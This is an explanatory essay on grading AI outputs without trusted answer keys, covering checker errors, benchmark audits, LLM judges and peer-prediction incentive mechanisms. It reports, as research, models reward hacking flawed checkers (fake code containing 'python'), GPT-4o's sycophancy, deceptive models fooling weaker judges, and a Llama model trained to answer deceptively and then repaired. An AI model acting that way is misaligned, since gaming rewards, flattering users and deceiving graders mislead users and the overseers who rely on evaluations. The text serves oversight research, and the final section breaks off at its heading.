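# Settling ground truth for AI evaluation when no trusted judge exists

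## What does it mean to grade an AI's answer when no trusted judge exists?

Developers of AI systems usually check whether an answer is correct by grading it against the ground truth, meaning the correct answer. For an arithmetic problem, the ground truth is in an answer key. For software, it is usually a set of tests that the code has to pass. Where neither exists, developers use a grader, a person or another model that reports whether the output is right. These methods work only if the key, the tests or the grader can be trusted. Economists and blockchain designers have built mechanisms meant to work without that trust, by paying graders according to what other graders report.

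Developers use grades to evaluate AI models and to train them. In evaluation, a developer runs a finished model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, and counts how many it gets right. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says these scores inform the company's decisions about safety and about which models to deploy. In training, the developer uses the grades to change the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT by giving the model a prompt, rating its responses, and adjusting it so that higher-rated responses become more likely. This rating is called the reward.

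### What a wrong grade does

A wrong grade in an evaluation makes a model's score wrong but doesn't change the model. If such errors affected every model equally, the ranking would stay the same, but they often don't. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tasks that turn plain-language questions into database queries, where correcting the questions and reference queries can change how the competing methods rank. The evaluator can still fix the answer key and score again.

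In training the model learns from the mistake, and how much harm follows depends on the kind of mistake. The simplest case is a checker that errs at random. Write ρ⁺ for the probability that it rewards a wrong answer and ρ⁻ for the probability that it rejects a right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, show that the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers then shrinks from 1 to

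J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

A checker that errs 20% of the time in each direction has J = 0.6. Right answers still earn higher rewards on average, so the model should still learn, but more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) puts the turning point at J = 0, below which wrong answers earn more than right ones and training makes the model worse. Models can tolerate a surprising amount of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. A different model collapsed when they flipped 30%.

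Real checkers tend to err in patterns, though, and a model can learn a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic with a deliberately broken checker. Because they could compute every true answer, they could see when reward and real accuracy diverged. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", one model began writing fake code that ended with an invented output, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly" instead, the model mostly opened with that word and still did the arithmetic, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The training method compares several responses to the same question, so the model has nothing more to learn from once all of them earn full reward.

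Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage than wrongly accepting bad ones. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected every answer in English, and one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved more or less as usual. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome well. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. These are toy problems with planted errors, so the exact figures shouldn't be relied on much elsewhere, but the asymmetry between the two kinds of error probably does apply more widely. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that wrongly marking an answer correct teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrongly marking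 one incorrect only withholds a reward.

### Four ways to be without a judge

The lack of a trusted judge can mean four different things, and they call for different remedies.

Experts could often establish the correct answer, but hiring them to check every answer would be too expensive. When OpenAI audited a coding benchmark of 731 tasks, it had five experienced engineers review each of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. That is feasible as a one-time check of a benchmark, but a single training run in the small arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues needed about 128,000 grades.

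In other cases the correct answer will become known, but too late. Suppose a model forecasts next year's inflation rate, or predicts that a drug will pass a trial that has just begun. Anyone can grade these predictions once the results are out, but a developer who wants to use them for training this week has nothing to compare them with.

For some tasks, only the system under evaluation has the skill to check its own work. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 research-level calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. They doubt that any single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them, yet the best AI agent solved 49. They could grade the agent's answers only because a specialist had already worked out each one. When a user gives such a system a new problem, few people, and perhaps nobody, can check the resulting calculation. A hard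 problem creates this situation only if its answer comes without a proof that people can check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of finding values that make a logical formula true. A person may be unable to find these values but can easily check them once the machine has produced them.

Finally, some questions have no agreed answer. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the two judges being compared both contradicted the official label on 15 items from a benchmark for AI judges. People who reviewed these items could not settle ten of them, and in six of those ten they found both candidate answers acceptable. Careless wording causes some of these cases, and rewriting the question can fix them. When people differ in taste or values, more money, time or skill won't produce an agreed answer.

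If the only obstacle is that true answers are too expensive to get for every question, an evaluator can buy them for a small sample and use them to keep graders honest. When the only problem is that the outcome isn't known yet, the evaluator can delay paying the graders until it is. Neither option helps if only the system being graded can check the answer. On a contested question, it isn't clear what an honest report should match, beyond the grader's own opinion.

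### Errors in the answer key

Recent audits strongly suggest that this problem affects ordinary benchmarks with answer keys as well as unusual tasks.

The answer key for Chandra and colleagues' physics problems was about as good as one could expect. The problems were unpublished, the experts who wrote them supplied the answers, and the evaluators converted every answer to a number to avoid using a language model to compare formulas, which they considered another source of error. At first, they thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had gotten several problems wrong. When they went back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra was right in all of those cases, and its only remaining failure was a problem that no model solved.

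Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for such errors in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They asked physicists to examine questions in their own subfields from six well-known physics benchmarks, and to find the source of every apparent failure by another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 308 cases, 194 came from a wrong reference answer, a missing assumption or an ambiguous question in the benchmark. Another 95 were correct answers that the scoring procedure marked wrong. In one of these, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key gave √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the scoring program awarded zero. Only 19 cases were real mistakes by the model. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by academic experts, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit.

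That rise needs careful interpretation because the higher score covers only the 116 of 202 questions that survived. The auditors' choice of cases was also biased. On four of the six benchmarks, they reviewed only questions the model had failed on every attempt, so they could not find wrong keys that matched the model's wrong answers. The same bias affects the physics experts who rechecked their solutions after Astra disagreed with them. Audits like these will mostly find errors that made a model look worse than it is.

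OpenAI audited the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and found that some tests rejected working code because they required details the instructions never mentioned. Others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. The company estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It had recommended the benchmark as the replacement for an earlier one with similar faults, and has now withdrawn the recommendation. Mistakes also spread because new benchmarks often borrow questions from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong labels that passed unchanged from one dataset into the next.

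Answer keys are still useful, and experts can often repair one once somebody gives them a reason to look. The specialists who wrote the unpublished physics problems corrected their own solutions. On a benchmark in condensed matter theory, the physicists working with Ansari and colleagues repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped only one. On four other benchmarks, they left the flawed questions out. But the audits show that a key can be wrong, because fallible people write it, so a model that disagrees with it may be right.

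### Why another grader does not fill the gap

Since 2023, the standard substitute for a missing answer key has been the LLM judge, a language model whose verdict on an output is taken as the grade. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed it for open-ended questions, which have no reference answer and for which human ratings are slow and expensive. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use these verdicts to compare models, filter training data and supply the reward in training. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most pipelines either treat the judge's output as ground truth or adjust it with rules of thumb.

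Collecting more verdicts from an LLM judge doesn't remove its biases. If a judge keeps picking the longer of two answers, the longer answers may be better, or the judge may be biased toward length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate these explanations, but a few trusted labels can test which one holds. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise finds that correcting a judge's errors requires answers labelled by humans. A judge can therefore help grade many more answers than people have labelled, but someone still has to provide some trusted labels.

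The weakness gets worse as the graded system improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which judges without a reference answer caught 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. Presumably a strong model's remaining mistakes are the ones that look right. A system that actively tries to mislead is even harder to grade. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) found that LLM judges did worse than chance against much larger deceptive models.

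Human raters can also be unreliable judges. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward contributed to the behaviour, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

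Mistaken human ratings are also hard to identify afterwards. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of a public dataset in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. One AI model, acting as arbitrator, confirmed 191 errors in the human choices. At least two of three arbitrators agreed on 118 of them, and all three agreed on only 38.

Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check directly. One well-known proposal is debate, in which AI models argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues tested a version on code and logic puzzles, where a second model criticised the first model's answer before the judge ruled. In three of five pairings of models, the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than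 the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and debate did not help. The gains are encouraging, but the judge has to rely partly on the critic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that nobody has verified whether AI overseers are themselves aligned with human intentions, and counts this as a core research gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

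### Paying for honesty

Another approach is to ask what incentives would make an untrusted grader report honestly, instead of looking for a trustworthy one. Answering that question requires a few ideas from game theory.

Suppose an employer without an answer key hires two graders to check the same answers. She pays each grader $1 every time their verdicts match. Half of the answers are right, and a careful check always shows which ones. Each grader can check and report honestly, or skip the work and report "right" every time. The table gives each grader's average pay per answer, with the first grader's listed first.

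| | Second grader is honest | Second grader always reports "right" |
|---|---|---|
| First grader is honest | $1, $1 | $0.50, $0.50 |
| First grader always reports "right" | $0.50, $0.50 | $1, $1 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone. Honesty by both graders is an equilibrium here, since either of them would lose 50 cents per answer by switching. A mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium, like this one, is called incentive compatible. But the bottom-right cell is an equilibrium too. It pays the graders just as much without their having to check the answers, and the employer learns nothing from it. Incentive compatibility therefore means that honesty is stable once the graders expect it of each other, but it doesn't guarantee that they will come to expect it.

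For forecasts there is a sturdier tool, the logarithmic scoring rule. A forecaster states a probability for each possible outcome and receives the logarithm of the probability she gave to the one that happened. If she believes that rain has probability q and reports p, she expects a score of

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is highest when p = q. With a true belief of 80%, reporting 80% gives her an expected score of about −0.50 in natural logarithms. Hedging at 50% gives −0.69, and boasting 99% gives −0.93, because the rare miss costs so much. (The scores are negative, so in practice an employer would add a fixed fee.) Honesty is her best policy whatever anyone else does.

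The rule requires a known outcome, so it suits the inflation forecast, where the employer can wait for one, but it can't be used when the outcome never becomes known. Peer prediction needs no answer key, because it scores a grader by how well her report predicts what other graders report. Schelling-point voting is named after the Schelling point, the answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. It pays voters for choosing the majority answer, in the hope that they will expect each other to choose the true one.

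## How can graders be rewarded for honesty without an answer key?

The employer who pays $1 for every match is using what economists call output agreement. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes this scheme as scoring a grader by how many questions she and another grader agree on. The employer's example showed that the scheme can pay lazy graders as much as careful ones. It has another fault, which didn't appear in the example because half of the answers were right and every check was perfect. When one verdict is much more common than the other, a grader who reaches the rarer one may expect her peer to disagree, and then she earns more by reporting the common verdict.

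*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) uses product reviews to show how paying for agreement can reward dishonesty. In the example, two kinds of product are equally common, and buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with the better kind and 45% of the time with the worse. A buyer who has a bad experience should conclude that she probably got the worse kind, but she should still think it 54% likely that the next buyer will have a good experience. If the review site pays her for agreeing with the next buyer, she does better to report a good experience.

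### Scoring a forecast of the peer's report

Miller and colleagues' remedy, the peer-prediction method, treats a grader's report as a forecast of what her peer will report. The employer must know in advance how common good answers are and how often graders make mistakes. When a report comes in, the employer uses it to calculate the probability of each possible report from a second grader. Once the second report arrives, the employer scores that forecast with the logarithmic scoring rule, treating the second report as the outcome. The grader only has to state her verdict. For the disappointed buyer, an honest review amounts to forecasting a good review with probability 54%, which scores −0.69 on average. A false review amounts to forecasting 71%, which scores −0.75 on average. She does better by telling the truth, even though she expects the next buyer to disagree with her.

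Now let the employer hire more realistic graders. Half of the AI's answers are good, and each grader judges an answer correctly with probability 0.8, making her mistakes independently of everyone else's. Two honest graders match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A grader who has judged an answer good should therefore put 68% on her peer's saying "good", up from 50% before she looked. To make the scores easier to read, the employer subtracts what a 50% forecast would earn, which is a constant and doesn't affect anyone's incentives. A match then pays ln(0.68/0.50) = +0.31 and a mismatch pays ln(0.32/0.50) = −0.45. If her peer is honest, a grader can expect

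honest report: 0.68 × 0.31 − 0.32 × 0.45 ≈ +0.07

false report: 0.32 × 0.31 − 0.68 × 0.45 ≈ −0.21.

Miller and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium, provided that knowing a grader's verdict changes the odds on her peer's. The proof also requires that the graders and the employer start from the same probabilities (a common prior) and that graders care only about their average pay.

The common-prior condition is hard to meet. Suppose one grader believes that the AI gets 95% of its answers right, while the employer's formula still assumes 50%. When this grader judges an answer bad, she concludes that she has probably made a mistake and that there is a 70% chance her peer will say "good". She expects to earn −0.22 for reporting "bad" and +0.08 for reporting "good", so she lies. This could easily happen to anyone grading a model with a strong reputation.

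Even with a common prior, honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If every grader always says "good", their reports match and each earns +0.31 per answer, more than four times what honest reporting earns. A grader who said "bad" instead would earn −0.45, so nobody gains by switching. This is called an uninformative equilibrium because the reports are the same whether the answers are good or bad.

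Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, call such equilibria the Achilles heel of the method. They cite a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that, with two graders, one question and two possible verdicts, every incentive-compatible mechanism that asks only for verdicts has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more than honesty. To make honesty worthwhile, the employer has to pay more for matching a peer's "good" than for contradicting it, and likewise for "bad". Honest graders sometimes disagree and collect the lower payments, while graders who all give whichever verdict pays more when matched avoid them by always agreeing.

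Experimental results are mixed on how much this matters with real people. Shnayder and colleagues consider a 2014 experiment by Xi Alice Gao and others compelling evidence that it does. Another experiment from the same year found no such problem, but its participants had many possible answers, which makes it harder to settle on one.

### Asking graders what the others will say

According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, an employer who doesn't know how her graders' verdicts are related can either ask the graders about it or give each of them several questions.

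Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, took the approach of asking. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be among the others. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Its score is

ln(x / y),

where x is the share of respondents who gave the answer and y is the geometric mean of their predictions for it. A second component of the score rewards accurate predictions.

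The method relies on a grader's opinion being some evidence that the opinion is common. In the running example, a grader who judged an answer good predicts that 68% of the others will say "good", and one who judged it bad predicts 32%. When a large crowd grades an answer that really is good, 80% say "good", but the geometric mean of the predictions is only 58.5%, so "good" scores +0.313. The verdict "bad" gets 20% against a mean prediction of 37.2%, so it scores −0.621. A grader who judged an answer good is 80% sure she is right, so she expects 0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 0.621 ≈ +0.13 from reporting honestly and about −0.43 from lying. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the verdict is exactly as common as predicted and scores ln 1 = 0.

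Prelec proved that respondents maximise their expected score by answering honestly, even if they think they are in the minority. They must still share a prior, but the employer no longer has to know it.

In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same comparison to choose an answer rather than to pay people. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than predicted. For example, a proof might contain a subtle error that 60% of its checkers miss. Those checkers expect 90% of the others to approve the proof. The remaining 40% find the error but realise that it is easy to miss, so they expect 70% to approve. The average prediction is 82% approval, but only 60% approve. Rejection is more popular than predicted, so the rule rejects the proof, which a majority vote would accept.

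The researchers tried the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. MIT News reports that it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote, and 22 to 24% fewer than two methods that took people's confidence into account. These questions had known answers, so the researchers could count the errors. *Surprising Popularity* points out that the rule can also be applied to questions whose answers nobody will ever learn, even the morality of abortion. It's much less clear what a surprisingly popular answer would be evidence of there.

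Prelec's payments have practical drawbacks. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that designers will adopt mechanisms that ask for predictions, because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities and the forms are cumbersome. The guarantee also holds only as the number of respondents grows without limit. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, object that so many graders are unaffordable when every item needs its own. A later version by Jens Witkowski and David Parkes works for small groups, but they note that graders can again earn the maximum by all giving the same answer every time.

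### Subtracting agreement across different tasks

With a single task, an employer can't tell whether two graders agree because both looked at the answer or because both always say "good". Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore gave each grader several tasks, so that the employer can also see how often one grader's verdict on one answer matches the other's verdict on an unrelated answer.

In the simplest version of the mechanism, two graders share one answer, and each also grades another that the employer uses for comparison. A grader earns 1 point if the two agree on the shared answer. She loses 1 point if her verdict on her comparison answer equals her peer's verdict on a different one. Honest graders in the running example agree on a shared answer 68% of the time and on unrelated answers 50% of the time, so each earns

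0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18

on average. Graders who always say "good" agree on everything, and earn 1 − 1 = 0. Graders who toss coins also earn 0. One who reports the opposite of what she saw while her peers are honest earns 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18.

The subtraction also helps the grader who thinks that 95% of the answers are good. Suppose she is right and has just judged an answer bad. She still expects her peer to say "good", but she now thinks there is a 30% chance that her peer will say "bad", while graders in this pool say "bad" only 23% of the time. She therefore expects to earn about 0.30 − 0.23 = 0.07 by reporting "bad" and to lose the same amount by reporting "good". Neither she nor the employer has to enter the 95% into a formula.

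Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives graders a higher payoff. Graders can differ in ability as long as each is right more than half the time. The proofs assume that graders cannot tell the tasks apart before working on them, and that they can't collude because they don't know who their peers are.

A grader who guesses earns nothing, so the employer can make careful work worthwhile by multiplying all the payments until 0.18 points is worth more than the effort. The multiplier may have to be large. For graders with accuracy p, honest work earns

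2 (2p − 1)² × P(good) × P(bad)

points per answer. That comes to 0.18 in the running example, but only 0.034 if 95% of the answers are good, and 0.02 if the answers are evenly split and the graders are right 60% of the time. Strong models produce mostly good answers, and hard questions make graders less accurate, so the incentive is weakest where an evaluator would most like to use it.

Everyone being lazy is still an equilibrium here, although it pays nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that it stops being one if each grader has some chance, however small, of being paired with a peer who is sure to work honestly. The employer doesn't need to know who these peers are, but she may have to pay a great deal. If 1% of peers are honest and the rest always say "good", a grader who switches to honest work gains only 0.01 × 0.18 = 0.0018 points per answer.

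The mechanism handles two verdicts, but with more, graders paid only for exact matches may earn more by merging neighbouring grades. Suppose answers can be "wrong", "flawed" or "right", in proportions of 30%, 30% and 40%. Two honest graders match 60% of the time and would match 34% of the time by chance, so each earns the difference, 0.26. In another 24% of cases, one says "wrong" and the other says "flawed". If both agree to call every flawed answer "wrong", they match 84% of the time, against 52% by chance, and their pay rises to 0.32.

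Exact matching is safe when seeing one grade lowers the chance that a peer gave any other grade, but this condition often seems to fail. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given each other on 104 questions. About a third of the questions with three possible grades met the condition, and none of those with four or five did.

Their solution, the correlated agreement mechanism, counts two grades as a match whenever they occur together more often than chance would predict. Write P(i, j) for the probability that two honest graders give grades i and j to the same answer, and P(i) and P(j) for how common each grade is overall. The mechanism awards a point to every pair of grades for which

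Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)

is positive, and subtracts the same score computed across different tasks. Honest graders collect the sum of all the positive values of Δ. No other strategy can do better, because it would have to leave out some positive values or include negative ones. If a grader always gives the same grade, positive and negative values cancel and she earns 0.

With the three grades above, "wrong" and "flawed" now count as a match, and graders earn 0.32 whether they report honestly or merge the two. An employer who needs to know which answers are merely flawed therefore may not find out. To use the mechanism, the employer also needs to know which values of Δ are positive. The employer can estimate that from the reports, but only with many tasks, and the mechanism's guarantee then becomes approximate.

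### Rewarding information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, found a common principle behind these designs. They propose paying each grader the mutual information between her reports and her peer's, which measures how much one set of reports reveals about the other. Shannon's version is

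I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) ln [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ],

summed over all pairs of reports x and y.

The argument for honesty uses a standard result, the data-processing inequality. A grader sees something, called her signal, and decides what to report. Lying, guessing and shading a verdict are all ways of processing the signal, and processing can never increase the information it carries about someone else's report. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is her best strategy whatever her peers do.

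In the running example, the mutual information between two honest graders is 0.07, which equals their average log score. Kong and Schoenebeck show that the two match because the log score estimates mutual information when graders are honest. Graders who always say "good" give each other no information, yet their log score was +0.31 because the employer's formula used the probabilities that honest graders would produce. Subtracting agreement across tasks avoids this error because it measures how the graders actually report.

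The dominance result is weaker than it may sound, because if a grader's peers report nothing informative, every report she could make earns zero, and she has no reason to spend effort on an honest one. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that a grader will work only if she expects enough of the others to work too.

Their scheme also isn't quite a mechanism, because the employer sees a sample of reports, not the underlying probabilities. With a fixed number of tasks, the average of any payment based on those reports is a polynomial in the probabilities. Shannon's formula contains a logarithm and is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of tasks lets her pay exactly that amount on average, as *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) notes. Earlier mechanisms with a dominant honest strategy needed infinitely many tasks.

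Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, solved this with a different measure of information. The employer divides the tasks into two batches. For each batch, she counts how often the two graders reported good–good, good–bad, bad–good and bad–bad, and computes the determinant of that small table:

(good–good × bad–bad) − (good–bad × bad–good).

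The payment is the product of the two determinants. Its average is proportional to the square of the determinant of the true probabilities. This square is a polynomial and obeys the data-processing inequality. For honest graders in the running example, the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09, and its square is 0.0081. If both graders always say "good", three of the four cells are empty, so the determinant is 0.

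Kong proved that honesty is a dominant strategy with as few as 2C tasks, where C is the number of possible verdicts, so four tasks are enough when the verdicts are "good" and "bad". The employer needs no prior knowledge, and the graders don't have to share a prior. The proof assumes that the graders regard the tasks as similar, use the same strategy on each, and don't communicate.

These results describe average pay, and with four tasks the actual pay depends mostly on chance. An honest grader in the running example would receive nothing about 92% of the time, gain a point about 6% of the time and lose one about 2% of the time. More tasks would make the payments steadier. Kong's score may be more useful for ranking graders over many tasks. If at least three graders are informative and their errors are independent given the truth, the differences between their expected scores are proportional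 to differences in how well their reports track the truth. Researchers have since computed such scores with and for language models. Qiu and colleagues use a language model to estimate a log score for written answers, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, apply the determinant to the verdicts of several language models.

### Flipped reports and cheap cues

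These mechanisms all reward reports that are informative about other reports, but such reports can still be false or about the wrong thing. The table gives the average pay in several situations from the running example. "Length" means graders call long answers good and short ones bad. Half of the answers are long, length is unrelated to quality, and two graders who judge by length agree 95% of the time. The columns use different units, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

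| | Log score | Agreement minus agreement across tasks | Squared determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | +0.07 | 0.18 | 0.008 |
| All always say "good" | +0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| One flips, her peer is honest | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.008 |
| All flip | +0.07 | 0.18 | 0.008 |
| All report length | +0.27 | 0.45 | 0.051 |
| One is honest, her peer reports length | −0.07 | 0 | 0 |

If all graders say "good" when they mean "bad" and the reverse, they agree as often as honest graders and earn the same. This breaks none of the assumptions, because the theorems guarantee only that no strategy beats honesty, and they allow relabelled reports to tie with it. When everyone flips, the reports look like honest reports on answers with good and bad exchanged. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that no truthful mechanism can do better without prior knowledge of how the graders' signals are distributed. Under Kong's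 score, even a single grader can flip without earning less, since both determinants change sign and their product stays the same.

Dasgupta and Ghosh regard universal flipping as unnatural and risky, and Shnayder and colleagues doubt that graders would bother to coordinate it for no gain. That seems right if graders care only about their pay, as the theory assumes. The fact that flipping pays no more than honesty is less reassuring when graders have a stake in the result. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases, like that of a reviewer who wants to send customers to a particular restaurant.

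The length strategy is more worrying because it earns graders more than honesty does. Graders who all report length earn 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 per answer, two and a half times the honest 0.18, for almost no work. Under the determinant score, they earn about six times as much as honest graders. A lone honest grader among them earns nothing, because her verdicts are unrelated to theirs. Graders can arrive at this strategy without communicating if each expects the others to take the same shortcut. Shnayder and colleagues mention the length of an essay, the average number of syllables per word, and the colour of a picture's top-left pixel as cues that graders could use.

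The assumption that fails is that each grader receives one private signal and chooses only how to report it. A grader who reads an answer learns something about its quality and also sees how long it is. To report only on quality, she has to discard the information about length, which by the data-processing inequality can lower her pay but never raise it. Visible differences such as length also undermine the assumption that graders can't tell tasks apart beforehand. Graders who base their verdicts on the first letter of each question could agree every time, and if the letters split the questions evenly, they would earn 0.50 without reading any further. Randomizing the order of the tasks prevents graders from agreeing to say "good" on the third one, but they can still coordinate using a cue in the question itself.

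Shnayder and colleagues show that the correlated agreement mechanism is safe from this if honest reports on the intended question earn more than the best possible reports based on any other cue. In the running example, the graders would have to judge quality correctly about 97.4% of the time to match the pay for reporting length. An employer with graders that accurate would need peer prediction much less. Kong mentions a design for such cases that assumes more sophisticated graders know what less sophisticated ones believe. Gao and colleagues instead suggest spot checks that compare a random fraction of the reports with the ground truth.

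## Does peer prediction work on language models?

The mechanisms described so far pay graders who choose between a few verdicts, but an AI's answer to a hard question can run to hundreds of words. Two long answers almost never match exactly, so an employer can't count how often they agree. A language model can instead estimate how well one answer predicts another, because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. Qiu and colleagues built a peer-prediction score on this idea and used it both to evaluate models and to train them. They had answer keys but kept them out of the scoring, so they could check afterwards whether better answers had earned higher scores.

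### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Several AI models, the participants, answer the same question. In each round one participant is the source, whose answer earns the score, and another is the target. A separate model, the expert, predicts the target's answer twice, first without the source's answer and then with it. The source's score is

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

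which measures how much the source's answer helped. Every participant is paired with every other in both roles, and its scores are added up. Despite its name, the expert can be much weaker than the participants, since it only has to predict what they will write.

The expert's prompt describes the source and target as two students, Alice and Bob, and includes their answers to three earlier questions. The researchers then calculate the probability that the expert would write Bob's latest answer word for word. In their example, the law question is when the best evidence rule does not apply, and one participant, Eve, replies with nonsense about a mind-reading specialist. Her answer lowers the log-probability of another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so she loses 16.4 points.

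In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to explain why a good answer should help predict other answers. The puzzle asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is 4, because travelling around a circle adds a turn, but most people say 3, the ratio of the radii. The puzzle appeared in a 1982 SAT, and its setters got it wrong too. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can guess that most others will say 3, but someone who says 3 is unlikely to foresee anyone saying 4. The surprisingly popular rule uses the same asymmetry but requires people to state their predictions, whereas here the expert makes the predictions for them.

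The first of two theorems is that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score. A participant is honest if it reports the answer it believes, even if that answer is wrong. The proof adapts one by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu. An honest source's average score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, and the data-processing inequality implies that distorting the answer can't increase that information. Participants also can't gain by all giving the same stock answer, because the expert can learn to expect it, and the source's answer then adds no information. The theorem assumes that participants and experts share a prior, and that the experts report their probabilities honestly, for which they receive their own log score.

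The second theorem drops the shared prior. It assumes instead that everyone's beliefs come from the same population and differ by a limited amount, and it averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants (n) and experts (m):

m, n ≥ [16 (I₀ + L₀) / ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ].

Here I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, L₀ limits how far two agents' probabilities for the same answer can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by lying. With I₀ = L₀ = 1, |A| = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,470 participants and as many experts. I₀ would be much larger for long written answers, since Eve's answer alone moved a log-probability by 16.4. The experiments used at most 16 participants and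 a handful of experts. The formula's numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so smaller groups may well be enough in practice, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They told one copy to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many. The 37,079 questions came from seven public datasets and covered 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law.

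They first trained the Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. Its accuracy fell from 50.80% to 43.10% after the shortest training run and to 34.24% after the longest. To repair it, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and trained the damaged model on 120,000 of these pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer. This raised the accuracy of the least damaged version to 47.70% and that of the most damaged to 43.23%.

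The paper says this recovers most of the drop. By these figures, it recovers about 60% in the mildest case, 50% in the middle one and 54% in the worst, which is still impressive for such a small expert. When an LLM judge chose the pairs instead, the model recovered less, even though the larger of the two judges tried had 7 billion parameters.

However, the experiment's conditions were fairly favourable to the method. Three of the four participants were honest, so the high-scoring answers would mostly have come from honest copies of Llama. Learning from those answers could bring a damaged model back towards its original accuracy, but it isn't clear why it would improve the model beyond that, and Qiu and colleagues report that the same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama. They also chose all the pairs before training began, so the model had no chance to discover new kinds of answer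 that score well without being true. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model that trains continually on such a score would end up honest.

### Weak experts and stronger liars

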